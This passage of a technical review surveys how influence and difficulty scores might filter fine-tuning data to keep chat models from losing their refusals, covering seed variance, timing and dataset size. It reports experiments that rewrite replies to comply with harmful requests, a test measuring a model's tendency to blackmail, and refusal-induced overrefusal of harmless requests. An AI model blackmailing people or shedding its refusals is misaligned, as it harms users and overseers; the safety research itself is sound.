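Their coding experiment supports this. A model trained only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides of issues, though nothing in a coding problem obviously teaches either. In another test, they cut off the official assistant's answers just before a behavior appeared and had the model without assistant training continue them. For most behaviors, the continuation showed the same behavior, so the model could already produce it. Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, which suggests that assistant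 training taught those two.

But filtering removed only one of the two behaviors that training had taught. The model still validated feelings after the high-scoring examples were deleted, perhaps because many documents each contribute to this behavior slightly and none of the scores could identify them all. Filtering worked somewhat better on it when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like data.

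Suppose a behavior appears in full once a model has trained on any 50 examples of a certain kind, and a dataset contains 1,000 of them. If a filter correctly identified and removed 900, the behavior would still appear in full because 100 would remain. If the dataset contained only 60 such examples, removing 54 would probably end the behavior. The filter finds 90% of the examples in both cases, so the results differ only because of how many the dataset contained.

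Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger model. The company's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with replies from another Gemini model, and Flash began to doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing their Gemini replies with replies from other models removed the habit. The team found the same contrast when it tried both changes on 540 role-playing prompts and measured the model's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test.

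They conclude that estimating the effect of removing a little data is useful when a behavior requires a few particular examples, but not when any large enough part of the data produces it. Replacement both removes replies that show the habit and adds replies that show the opposite, so its success doesn't prove that the original replies were the main cause.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated these two effects for refusals. They ranked OLMo2-7B's assistant-training data with EK-FAC and deleted 2.5% of it from one end of the ranking or the other. On HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model, the score was 0.841 with no deletion. It was 0.825 whether they deleted the examples ranked as weakening refusals or those ranked as strengthening them, and 0.806 when they deleted examples at random.

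The researchers then kept the same prompts but rewrote the replies to comply with harmful requests. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples lowered the HarmBench score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. So the ranking had found prompts where changing the reply has an unusually large effect, even though deleting those examples did almost nothing. Rewriting replies as refusals made the model safer on most tests, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Its score on a test of harmless requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252 in the worst case.

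This result seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's success in filtering out refusals, but they deleted at least four times the share of the data, and their best rankings came from a probe and an LLM judge, not EK-FAC. If a few percent of the documents teach refusal, deleting 2.5% with an imperfect ranking could easily leave enough of them for the model to still learn to refuse.

This account also fits the other results. In the financial mixture, only the risky documents caused misalignment, and a good detector could delete nearly all of them. The harmful behavior Xiao and Aranguri studied probably also depended on a limited set of preference pairs, since deleting 8% of the data removed most of the behavior. In the career-advice dataset, every example could contribute, so deleting a fifth of them barely helped. When a broad range of documents elicited a behavior, the choice of scoring method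 hardly mattered.

Benign fine-tuning looks more like the cases where many examples cause the damage. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 random Alpaca examples severely weakened refusals, which suggests that nearly any data can suppress the habit of refusing and that the damage doesn't depend on a few harmful examples. If so, deleting the top few percent by any score will leave enough data to cause the same damage. Bach and colleagues' filter doesn't contradict this, because it discarded 80% of each batch.

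Before computing any scores, a developer can check whether a few examples cause the damage by fine-tuning the model on several small random samples of the dataset. If each sample weakens refusals about as much as the full dataset does, the damage doesn't depend on a few examples, and deleting only a few won't prevent it. If the effects vary widely between samples, a minority of examples may be responsible, and it is worth testing whether a score can find them by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining.

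## How much scores change between runs and during training

Filtering by score works only if the ranking of examples carries over from the run that produced it to the run that trains the final model. It may not carry over if the runs differ by chance or if the scores are computed at the wrong point in training. Scoring before any training would take the least compute, but a well-known result about GraNd scores computed at that point turned out to be wrong.

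### Scores taken before training

Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd could pick out useful images even in networks with random weights, which was surprising because such networks have learned nothing about the images. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with an updated version of the original code and with a separate, much faster implementation. Keeping the images with the highest GraNd scores before training gave no better accuracy than keeping random ones, and worse accuracy in the faster implementation.

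The score mostly tracked the input norm, which is the length of an image's list of pixel values and has nothing to do with the network. Kirsch explained this with a very simple classifier. It multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each of C classes, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

The loss is −log of the probability of the correct class. For the row w_j that belongs to class j, its gradient is

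g_j = (p_j − y_j) x

Here p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every row's gradient is a multiple of x, so the length of the whole gradient is a product:

‖g‖ = ‖p(x) − y‖ · ‖x‖

The first factor is the prediction error that EL2N averages over runs, and the second is the input norm. An untrained network gives every class a probability of roughly 1/C, whatever the image. With ten classes, the error is then √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²), or about 0.95, for every image, so the scores differ only because of the input norm. After a few epochs the errors differ widely, which would explain why GraNd becomes useful later. Real networks have many layers, so the formula is only a guide, but GraNd scores computed before training had a strong rank correlation with the input norm in all three implementations that Kirsch checked.

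The original result came from a bug in loading saved networks. The code specified checkpoint 0, the untrained network, but the software library treated 0 as a missing number and loaded the latest checkpoint, so the scores "before training" came from trained networks. Kirsch did reproduce the paper's EL2N result at epoch 20, and GraNd at epoch 20 worked about as well. Both scores had strong rank correlations with forgetting counts and little correlation with GraNd before training.

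This failure doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning a chat model, because the model has already learned a great deal and its errors differ from one example to the next. But it shows that runs can agree on a useless score. The input norm is the same in every run, so a score that tracks it can be very consistent without being useful. Reply length could play the same role in fine-tuning. In the experiment by Bach and colleagues, the gradient norm at the starting weights favored very short replies. Two runs could agree almost perfectly on such a ranking because reply length doesn't change with the random seed.

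### How far separate runs disagree

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured how much difficulty scores such as forgetting counts, EL2N and GraNd vary between runs. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared rankings averaged over five runs with rankings averaged over five other runs.

Depending on the score, the median change in an image's rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. The least stable images moved by 10% to 40%. When each ranking was used to cut the dataset in half, 5% to 20% of the images landed on different sides of the cut. Two random cuts would disagree about half the images, so the scores contain a lot of information. But whether a developer kept or deleted 2,500 to 10,000 of the images would still depend on chance.

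Scores generally varied more for difficult examples than for easy ones. This matters for a safety filter of the kind Bach and colleagues propose, because the filter deletes difficult examples. Easy examples can also change rank, since their scores are so close together that a small change can move one past many others.

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose each run's score is a stable part plus independent noise, and the scores from two single runs have a correlation of r. Two averages of k runs each then have a correlation of

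k r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

Paul and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.75 between GraNd scores from one untrained network and the average over ten. On these assumptions, scores from two single networks would correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. If that correlation is 0.55, the formula gives 0.86 between two averages of five networks and 0.92 between two averages of ten. That fits their finding that averaging more than 10 to 20 runs adds little. EL2N scores at epoch 10 behaved similarly. In their tests, scores from a single network were clearly worse for pruning than averaged scores.

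Different difficulty scores agree fairly well when averaged over many runs. Kwok and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between examples. This combination weighted all the scores nearly equally and accounted for about 85% of the variation. They interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

If general difficulty doesn't track how much an example erodes alignment, switching from one difficulty score to another probably won't help much. Combining the scores doesn't remove the variation between runs either. When Kwok and colleagues used the scores' shared component as a score, it varied about as much as the average individual score. GraNd and EL2N also tend to have correlated errors within a run, so their agreement in a single run is weak evidence that either measures a lasting property of the example.

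### Runs that start from the same model

Every fine-tuning run starts from the same chat model, so under full fine-tuning, gradient length at the starting weights is identical for every seed, and averaging over seeds would change nothing. With LoRA, the first gradients vary somewhat between seeds because it normally starts one of its two small matrices at zero and fills the other with random numbers. Once training begins, the order of the data also differs between runs, and the weights diverge.

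The most relevant figures for influence scores come from Paulo and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model on their datasets of bad advice. Even with correlations this high, the choice of seed affects which examples are deleted, because a filter uses only one end of the ranking. If the scores follow a bell curve, two seeds would share about 60% to 70% of their top fifth. A developer who deleted the top 1,180 pieces of career advice would delete roughly 350 to 470 different ones after scoring with another seed.

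The part of the scores that the seeds agree on is still useful. The 15-point gap between deleting from the top and from the bottom of the ranking was an average over twelve new runs, so the ranking didn't only reflect chance effects in one run. By the formula above, averaging the scores over four seeds would raise the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96, but it would take four times as much compute.

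Influence scores can be much less stable than this. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits under two data orders that differed only in which of two images of the digit 1 came first. An image received a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and a related method called TRAK all selected inconsistent sets of examples when the data order changed. The experiment was very small, so it is hard to know how much of the instability carries over to a language model trained on thousands of examples.

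Panda and colleagues also point out that an average effect can leave out information a developer needs. In their example, deleting one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but someone who trains once will probably see a benefit only from the first deletion, while someone who trains many times and keeps the best model should prefer the second. Similarly, an example that badly damages refusals in one run out of ten may matter more to a cautious developer than one that damages them slightly every time.

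f-INE instead measures how easily someone could tell from the results of training whether a run included the example. Its score, μ, is the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves, one for runs with the example and one for runs without it. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect. Estimating the curves directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE uses the individual steps of a single run. It compares how well the gradients of batches with and without the example match the gradient of the test question.

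In the digit experiment, f-INE was far more consistent across seeds than the other methods. Panda and colleagues also used it on Llama-3.1-8B to find planted examples that steered the model's opinions, but that experiment doesn't test it on benign fine-tuning. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* takes a similar approach, looking for examples that drastically change the spread of outcomes over many runs, even when the average stays the same.

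Many influence studies don't measure how much scores vary between runs, because repeating runs takes a lot of compute. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions on small language models, used a single seed for training and scoring. It lists the scores' known sensitivity to randomness in training as a limitation.

### When to compute the score

Forgetting counts are the simplest case of why timing matters. An example can't be counted as forgotten until the model has seen it at least twice, so every count is zero after one pass through the data. According to Paul and colleagues, Toneva and colleagues found that early and late forgetting scores agreed well only after about 25 epochs of a 200-epoch run and stabilized after 75. Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer epochs.

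When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, its safety collapsed only after its weights had started changing more slowly. They found the same pattern for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca and for Llama-2 on both datasets. Llama-3.1 also followed it on Dolly, but its safety declined more evenly on Alpaca.

A score computed at the starting weights describes a model that can still tolerate a good deal of movement. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for checkpoints where small movements mattered more. For the danger direction, they saved a checkpoint every 150 steps and calculated

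sensitivity = change in safety rating ÷ movement along the danger direction

The most sensitive checkpoints they list all come from the second half of runs of about 6,250 steps. For Qwen3-8B, they used step 5,850, more than 90% of the way through.

They then computed SQSD at insensitive weights to see how much this choice mattered. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the attack success rates after fine-tuning on each group were:

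| Starting weights for scoring | Top group | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Insensitive | 38.36% | 28.00% | 10.00% | 10.91% | 1.09% |

With the insensitive weights, the rates no longer fall from each group to the next, but the reversal between the third and fourth groups amounts to five answers out of 550. The change in the top group matters much more. Its attack success rate fell by almost half, which means the insensitive score missed many of the most damaging examples. The bottom group stayed safe, so the score was still good at finding harmless data.

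SQSD is less convenient than a score that a developer can compute before training, because finding a sensitive checkpoint takes a nearly complete pilot run with repeated safety tests. The ranking seems robust to the learning rate, at least on Qwen3-8B with Dolly. At every learning rate that Wang and colleagues tried, the attack success rate fell steadily from the top group to the bottom. The lowest learning rate did less damage, with an attack success rate of only 13.9% in the top group.

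Work on image models suggests scoring can be much quicker when accuracy is the goal. In 2026, *LoPrune* introduced a pruning method for LoRA fine-tuning of vision transformers, a common type of image model. It scores each image by its effect on LoRA's trainable weights, with an approximate correction for curvature. Averaging scores over as many as ten epochs improved accuracy by only 0.09% to 0.15% compared with a single epoch, so the method normally uses one epoch near the start of training.

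That result doesn't show that the ranking stayed the same as training continued, because image datasets contain so many similar examples that two rather different selections can give almost equal accuracy. Accuracy on the new task also starts improving early in fine-tuning, whereas refusals may hold for a long time and then fail. One scoring epoch could therefore be too early for safety even if it is enough for accuracy.

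### A consistent order of difficulty

The best evidence for stable difficulty in language models comes from preference training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured the model's preference at training step t by a margin:

margin = β log [π_t(preferred) ÷ π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π_t(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected)]

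Here π_t is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, π_ref is the probability the model assigned before DPO, and β is a constant. A pair's "learned step" is the step after which the margin stays above 0.4. Difficult pairs have a late learned step.

Across 40 runs (four models, each trained on ten different samples of the data), the models learned to tell the preferred reply from the rejected one in 300 pairs, and they learned the pairs in a very consistent order. The models never trained on these pairs, so the order couldn't simply reflect when each pair came up in training. The runs started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, which makes them closer to ordinary fine-tuning than CIFAR-10 runs are.

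Computing a learned step requires testing the model after every update, so Gao and colleagues used a substitute that needs less computation. They trained models on one half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and averaged three such measurements for each pair. For each of the four models, the average loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step. This shows that the substitute works, but it doesn't measure how closely two runs agree. The order was consistent, but using more models to measure the loss still improved the final result.

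Dropping the most difficult half of the pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percentage points over ordinary DPO. AlpacaEval 2 compares the quality of a model's answers to general requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, so it provides little evidence about whether a model refuses harmful requests. The experiment shows that language-model training can have a repeatable order of difficulty and that this order can be useful for selecting data, but it doesn't show whether the difficult examples are the ones that erode alignment.

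### Noise in the safety measurements

Even a perfectly stable score would be hard to check, because safety after fine-tuning also varies by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run with five seeds, keeping the data and settings the same, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

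Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but how much depended on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the share of harmful responses ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Part of the variation came from the test itself. Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the choice of words, and got different results each time. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

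Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this second kind of noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a model's responses to the same prompt flipped between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. Some of these errors cancel out in an overall attack success rate, but they matter to anyone who builds a target for an influence score from a few answers. Outside safety, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that seeds changed the overall scores and individual predictions of fine-tuned language models on standard language tests.

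A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of five to six points. In the single-run experiment by Bach and colleagues, the largest-gradient examples raised Qwen's attack success rate by 5.7 points more than random ones did. Chance could plausibly produce a gap that large, and about four runs per group would be enough to make it convincing. This noise estimate is pessimistic, since it comes from the noisiest case and from a different model and test. The groups also ranked in the same order on Llama, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

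This problem matters much less for larger effects. With the better danger direction, the top and bottom groups in the SQSD ranking differed by about 55 points on average, and Wang and colleagues tested at temperature zero. Fraser and colleagues also found a difference clearly larger than the noise between runs when they fine-tuned Llama, using five seeds, on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Harmfulness was far lower than after training on the original answers, although the questions and training procedure were the same. This result bears on difficulty scores because a model usually finds its own answers likely, so they should produce smaller losses and gradients. It fits the idea that difficult examples do more damage, but the two sets of answers also differed in style and length.

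## How an example's value depends on dataset size

What an example adds to training depends on what the other examples already cover, so a ranking that is the same in every run can still be misleading when the dataset grows or shrinks. In image classification, whether a developer should keep the examples ranked hardest or easiest can depend on the amount of data.

### Keeping hard or easy examples

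Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, derived this for the perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. A perceptron takes the inner product of its weights J with an input x and answers yes if the result is positive and no if it is negative. In their model, a "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels random inputs, and a "student" has to recover the teacher's weights from those examples. The student's error depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights:

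test error = angle between J and T ÷ 180°

To score the examples, they first train a rough student, called the probe, for a few epochs. The score is the margin:

margin = y (J_probe · x)

The label y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Examples with large margins lie far from the boundary between yes and no and are easy, while those with small margins are hard. A new student then trains to completion on only a fraction of the examples.

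In this model, the best examples to keep depend on the number of examples per weight. A thousand examples are plenty for a student with 20 weights but few for one with 2,000. Students trained on the hardest examples did much better than students trained on random ones when examples were plentiful, but worse when examples were scarce. In that case, it was better to keep the easiest.

A student with two weights shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights are (1, 0), so only the first number in an input determines its label. The easy example (3, 0.5) and the hard example (0.1, 2) both have the label yes. A student trained on a single example ends up with weights that point in the same direction as that example. Training on the easy example leaves the student 9.5° from the teacher, with an error of 5%. Training on the hard example leaves it 87° away, with an error of 48%, which is little better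 than guessing.

We can add the mirror image of each example, (3, −0.5) and (0.1, −2), also labeled yes. Any student that classifies both hard examples correctly must then be within 2.9° of the teacher, but a student can classify both easy examples correctly and be 80° off. Hard examples therefore determine the boundary precisely once there are enough of them to constrain every weight. A student with thousands of weights needs thousands of hard examples, and with fewer it mostly learns their irrelevant features. At dataset sizes between these extremes, Sorscher and colleagues found that examples of intermediate difficulty were the best to keep.

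A less accurate score justifies less deletion, even with unlimited data. In the paper's calculations, if the probe's weights point 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit rises to 46%.

The reversal also appeared with real images. Sorscher and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by EL2N score, averaged over ten networks, and trained fresh networks on subsets drawn from different amounts of starting data. Keeping the hard images worked better when the starting dataset was large, and keeping the easy ones worked better when it was small. They published this result as a graph without the accuracies, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They suggest that Toneva's and Paul's teams missed the reversal because both started from large datasets.

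On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the benefit of keeping hard images was small. These are the rates at which the correct class was among a network's top five guesses:

| Images kept | Random | EL2N (one network) | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| 60% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

Training on all the images gave 90.8%. The memorization score measures how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if it was trained on that image, and takes far more computation than EL2N. Repeated runs with the same settings had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so EL2N's advantage at 60% could be chance.

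It is unclear which case applies to fine-tuning. In the perceptron model, fine-tuning a language model with seven billion weights on 5,000 examples would count as extreme scarcity, because there is far less than one example per weight. But a pretrained model doesn't have to learn everything from those examples. When Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on a tenth of CIFAR-10, selected with EL2N, it matched or beat the same model fine-tuned on the whole dataset. The number of examples per weight is therefore a poor guide to scarcity for models that have already learned most of what they need.

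### When little data remains

Difficulty scores tend to fail when a developer deletes most of the data. Paul and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply under extreme pruning with both GraNd and EL2N. They suggest that the highest-scoring examples cover the data badly, so whole groups of ordinary images disappear from the training set. Sorscher and colleagues found uneven coverage on ImageNet, where pruning by score deleted most of the images in some classes and few in others. They had to guarantee each class a minimum number of images to get the results above.

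The very hardest examples can also be poor choices when only part of a dataset is kept. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, many of them atypical or mislabeled. After they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the best selection left out more.

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved that some of this failure is unavoidable for any method that scores each example and keeps a fixed share from one end of the ranking. As the dataset grows, the distribution of the kept examples approaches the original distribution restricted to the region where scores pass the cut-off. More data never fills in the rest of the distribution, because the method rejects every example outside that region.

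Suppose 90% of the examples of a certain kind have the label yes and 10% have the label no. A well-trained classifier gives yes a probability of 0.9, so its error is 0.1 on the yes examples and 0.9 on the no examples. A developer who keeps only the examples with the largest errors keeps only those labeled no, and a new model trained on them learns to predict no, even though yes is the more common label. This happened when Ayed and Hayou used GraNd to prune a simple classification problem. Keeping 20% of the data swapped the most common labels in two regions, and the resulting error didn't disappear however much data they started with.

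Their main theorem covers two-class classification with scores that depend on the label, as GraNd and EL2N do. If the model is flexible enough and some inputs can have either label, pruning by score does worse than random pruning when data is abundant and the share kept is below some threshold. A second theorem covers more classes and doesn't need a flexible model, but it only proves that every such score fails on some possible dataset.

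These proofs assume that the model stays the same size while the dataset grows without limit, and that training finds the best possible weights. Fine-tuning is nearly the opposite, with billions of weights and a few thousand examples. The theorems also give no threshold for how small the share of data kept must be, and Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that they might apply only to unrealistically large models. So they tested three scores, including GraNd, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The scores generally did worse than random selection when less than about 30% of the images remained.

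Their remedy is to include some random examples from those the score rejected and give them extra weight. If a developer keeps 20% of the data and picks a tenth of that share at random, each random pick counts 41 times as much as an example chosen by score. The training loss then matches that of the full dataset on average. This made GraNd more reliable, but random selection still did better in their simple classification problem when they kept only 10% of the data.

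*Coresets from Trajectories* describes two other ways image researchers have tried to preserve coverage. CCS samples from across the range of scores, and DUAL changes its selection as the share of deleted data increases.

A safety filter is meant to change the distribution, so the theorems don't show that it fails at its main purpose. They suggest that it may reduce task performance, especially if it removes most of the data. Many requests have several reasonable replies, and a filter that always rejects one kind, such as very short ones, changes which kind the model learns to give. The remedy would be counterproductive here because its random picks would restore the influence of the deleted examples, including any that damage refusals.

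### Difficulty scores on pretraining data

Early evidence from language models didn't favor difficulty scores. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, pruned a sample of web text with 7.6 billion tokens and pretrained small models (124 million parameters) on what remained. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text from the bottom, middle or top of each ranking. Their scores were EL2N, averaged over the tokens in a passage, a measure of how much of a passage a model could recite, and perplexity:

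perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token | earlier tokens))

A model gives a low perplexity to text that it finds predictable. The easiest text was not the best choice under any of the three scores. With perplexity, the middle of the ranking worked best, and training on the middle half lowered perplexity on new text by about 1% compared with training on everything. EL2N also worked best in the middle, but it did only about as well as random selection despite needing much more computation.

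Marion and colleagues varied how much text they kept but always started from the same 7.6 billion tokens, so their experiment doesn't show whether the best part of the ranking to keep changes with the size of the starting dataset. They also measured how well models predict text, which has little to do with whether those models refuse harmful requests.

The closest safety evidence that one ranking can work at several dataset sizes comes from Paulo and colleagues' work on bad career advice. The most influential examples did more damage than the least influential ones in training sets of 59, 295 and 590 examples. But all the examples were bad and they were ranked by influence, so the result may not carry over to benign data or difficulty scores.

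### More examples, more steps or a larger harmful share

To test how dataset size affects safety, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction of a model trained on harmful answers. With 3,000 examples, the weights moved about 8 units and the model's safety rating ended at 3.8. With 50,000, they moved about 12 units and the rating fell to −0.3.

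The original model's rating was about 5, so the larger dataset reduced safety more than four times as much with only one and a half times the movement. This fits the earlier finding that refusals persist through some movement and then fail quickly.

The extra damage may have come from longer training rather than from having more examples. Every run made ten passes through its data in batches of eight, so the smallest dataset took 3,750 training steps and the largest took 62,500. A model trained for 62,500 steps on only the smallest dataset's 3,000 examples might have been damaged just as much.

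The share of damaging examples is a third factor. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 damage refusals, and training makes three passes in batches of ten. A developer could change it in several ways:

| Change | Examples | Training steps | Damaging examples | Damaging share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Delete half at random | 5,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 10% |
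| Delete half at random, make six passes | 5,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Delete half by a score that finds 800 damaging examples | 5,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 4% |
| Add 10,000 harmless examples | 20,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

If Wang and colleagues chose their Alpaca examples at random, the share of damaging examples stayed roughly constant while the numbers of examples and training steps rose together. From their result, a developer can expect more erosion from a larger dataset trained in the usual way, but can't determine whether to use fewer examples or stop training sooner.

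The number of training steps matters in at least one case, since 59 pieces of bad career advice misaligned Paulo and colleagues' model only after many passes. Comparing a score with random deletion keeps the number of examples and steps equal, but doesn't show whether the score would work as well on a dataset ten times as large. Bach and colleagues varied the share of each batch that their filter kept, from 10% to 60%, which also changed how many examples the model trained on.

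Pruning studies also differ in whether they fix the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data. Paul and colleagues and Marion and colleagues fixed the number of steps, so models trained on smaller subsets saw each example more often. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Sorscher and colleagues fixed the number of passes, so smaller subsets also meant shorter training. If hard images take longer to learn, the shorter training could partly explain the advantage of easy images in small datasets. Training length can't explain the reversal in the perceptron model, though, because every student there trains to completion.

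### Testing for a reversal in safety

No study found so far shows that the most damaging end of a difficulty ranking changes with dataset size. Bach's team compared groups of 3,000 examples, Li's and Wang's teams compared groups of 1,000, and He's team compared groups of 100. These studies also used different scores, models and training settings, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

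The perceptron model doesn't predict what would happen, because its student starts with no earlier behavior to lose. In that model, an example is valuable if it helps the student find the right boundary. An example that teaches a chat model a lot about a new task may or may not weaken its refusals.

Dataset size may still matter. If examples with large gradients do most of their damage early in training, the longer runs that come with larger datasets could cause a reversal, though it would depend on the number of steps. Redundancy could also cause a reversal, since a small dataset has fewer near-copies of each easy example.

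In a suitable experiment, researchers could rank Alpaca examples by gradient length at the chat model's starting weights. This score doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset, so the top fifths of a small and a large random sample contain the same kind of examples in different numbers. Researchers could draw random samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 examples and take the top, middle and bottom fifths of each, plus a random fifth. This would give groups of 200, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, which they would match on reply length and type of task.

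They would then train on every group in batches of eight, either for three passes or for a fixed 1,250 steps. Three passes would take 75 steps for the smallest groups, 375 for the middle-sized ones and 3,750 for the largest. With 1,250 steps, the smallest groups would get 50 passes, the middle-sized ones ten and the largest one. If the most damaging group changed with size only when the number of passes was fixed, training length would be the likely cause. If it also changed when the number of steps was fixed, the number of distinct examples would matter, although the extra repetition in the smaller groups could still play a part.

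With five random seeds, this design needs 120 fine-tuning runs. If the attack success rate varies between seeds by about four points, as in the noisiest case that Fraser and colleagues reported, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A ten-point reversal would be easy to see, but a three-point reversal would not.

Further runs could isolate the effect of the share of damaging examples. Researchers would fix the dataset at 5,000 examples and training at 1,250 steps, then vary the proportion drawn from the most damaging group from 0% to 100%. If safety declined in proportion to that share, deleting even some of those examples would help. But if most of the damage appeared once they made up 10% of the data, a filter would have to find nearly all of them.

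## Using one model's scores for another model

Scoring a dataset can take more compute than fine-tuning on it. Calculating a gradient for every example takes about as much as one pass of training, and SQSD also needs a harmful model, a safe model and a nearly complete pilot run. Developers could avoid most of this by scoring the data with a small model and using the scores for a large one. Those who fine-tune a closed model through its owner's online service would have to score with a different model anyway, because they can't see the closed model's gradients. But one model's scores help with another only if the two respond to the data in similar ways.

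### Small image classifiers as stand-ins

Researchers first tried this with image classifiers, where the goal was accuracy. In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) used forgetting counts from the 20-layer ResNet20 to choose which half of CIFAR-10 to delete. They trained ResNet164 on the other half, and its error wasn't significantly higher than the 5.1% it reached with the full dataset. ResNet20 had a higher error, 7.6%, but it trained in 26 minutes instead of four hours. Forgetting counts from networks of different depths agreed about as well as counts from separate runs of one network.

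The method worked less well on two harder datasets. On ImageNet, Coleman and colleagues couldn't delete a significant share of the images without raising the error. On three million Amazon reviews, the selected examples were no better than random ones. But the large networks' own scores failed in the same way, so the problem was the scores themselves, not using them for another model.

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured an image's difficulty by how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer. At each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states and took the most common class among them. An image's prediction depth is the layer from which this class always matches the network's final answer. The depths were highly consistent between random seeds and between networks of similar design.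 Depths from ResNet18 and VGG16, which both scan images with small filters, matched each other more closely than depths from VGG16 and a plainer network without such filters.

Kwok and colleagues looked at individual images instead of overall agreement. They trained 20 networks of each of several designs and found that the average difficulty of many images differed between two designs by more than chance would explain. With most of the difficulty scores, the values for eight of the most sensitive images were enough to tell VGG-16 networks from ResNet-20 networks without error. Switching between these two designs changed the scores more than making a ResNet deeper did, and differences in size explained little.

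These findings are compatible. Suppose an image's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two 20-run averages then has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a shift of 1 is easy to detect even if it barely changes the image's place in the ranking. Still, Kwok and colleagues conclude that most images' scores depend on the model. The most sensitive images also looked harder than the least sensitive ones, which is a problem for a safety filter that deletes difficult examples.

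Such differences seem to matter little for accuracy. *Coresets from Trajectories* scores each image by how closely the changes in its loss during training follow the average changes for held-out images of the same class. On ImageNet, four other networks (ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) trained on the images that scored highest with ResNet-18. Their accuracy was always within 1% of what they reached on images chosen with their own scores. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the rankings agreed. Refusals may also be more sensitive than accuracy to such differences, because a hundred damaging examples that another model's ranking misses could be enough to weaken them.

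### Small language models as stand-ins

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, asked whether changing the training data affects small and large language models alike. They trained models of several sizes from scratch on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute to train than models with 760 million, yet the datasets that gave the smaller models lower losses generally did the same for the larger ones. This agreement held even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing. It weakened for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two question-answering tests.

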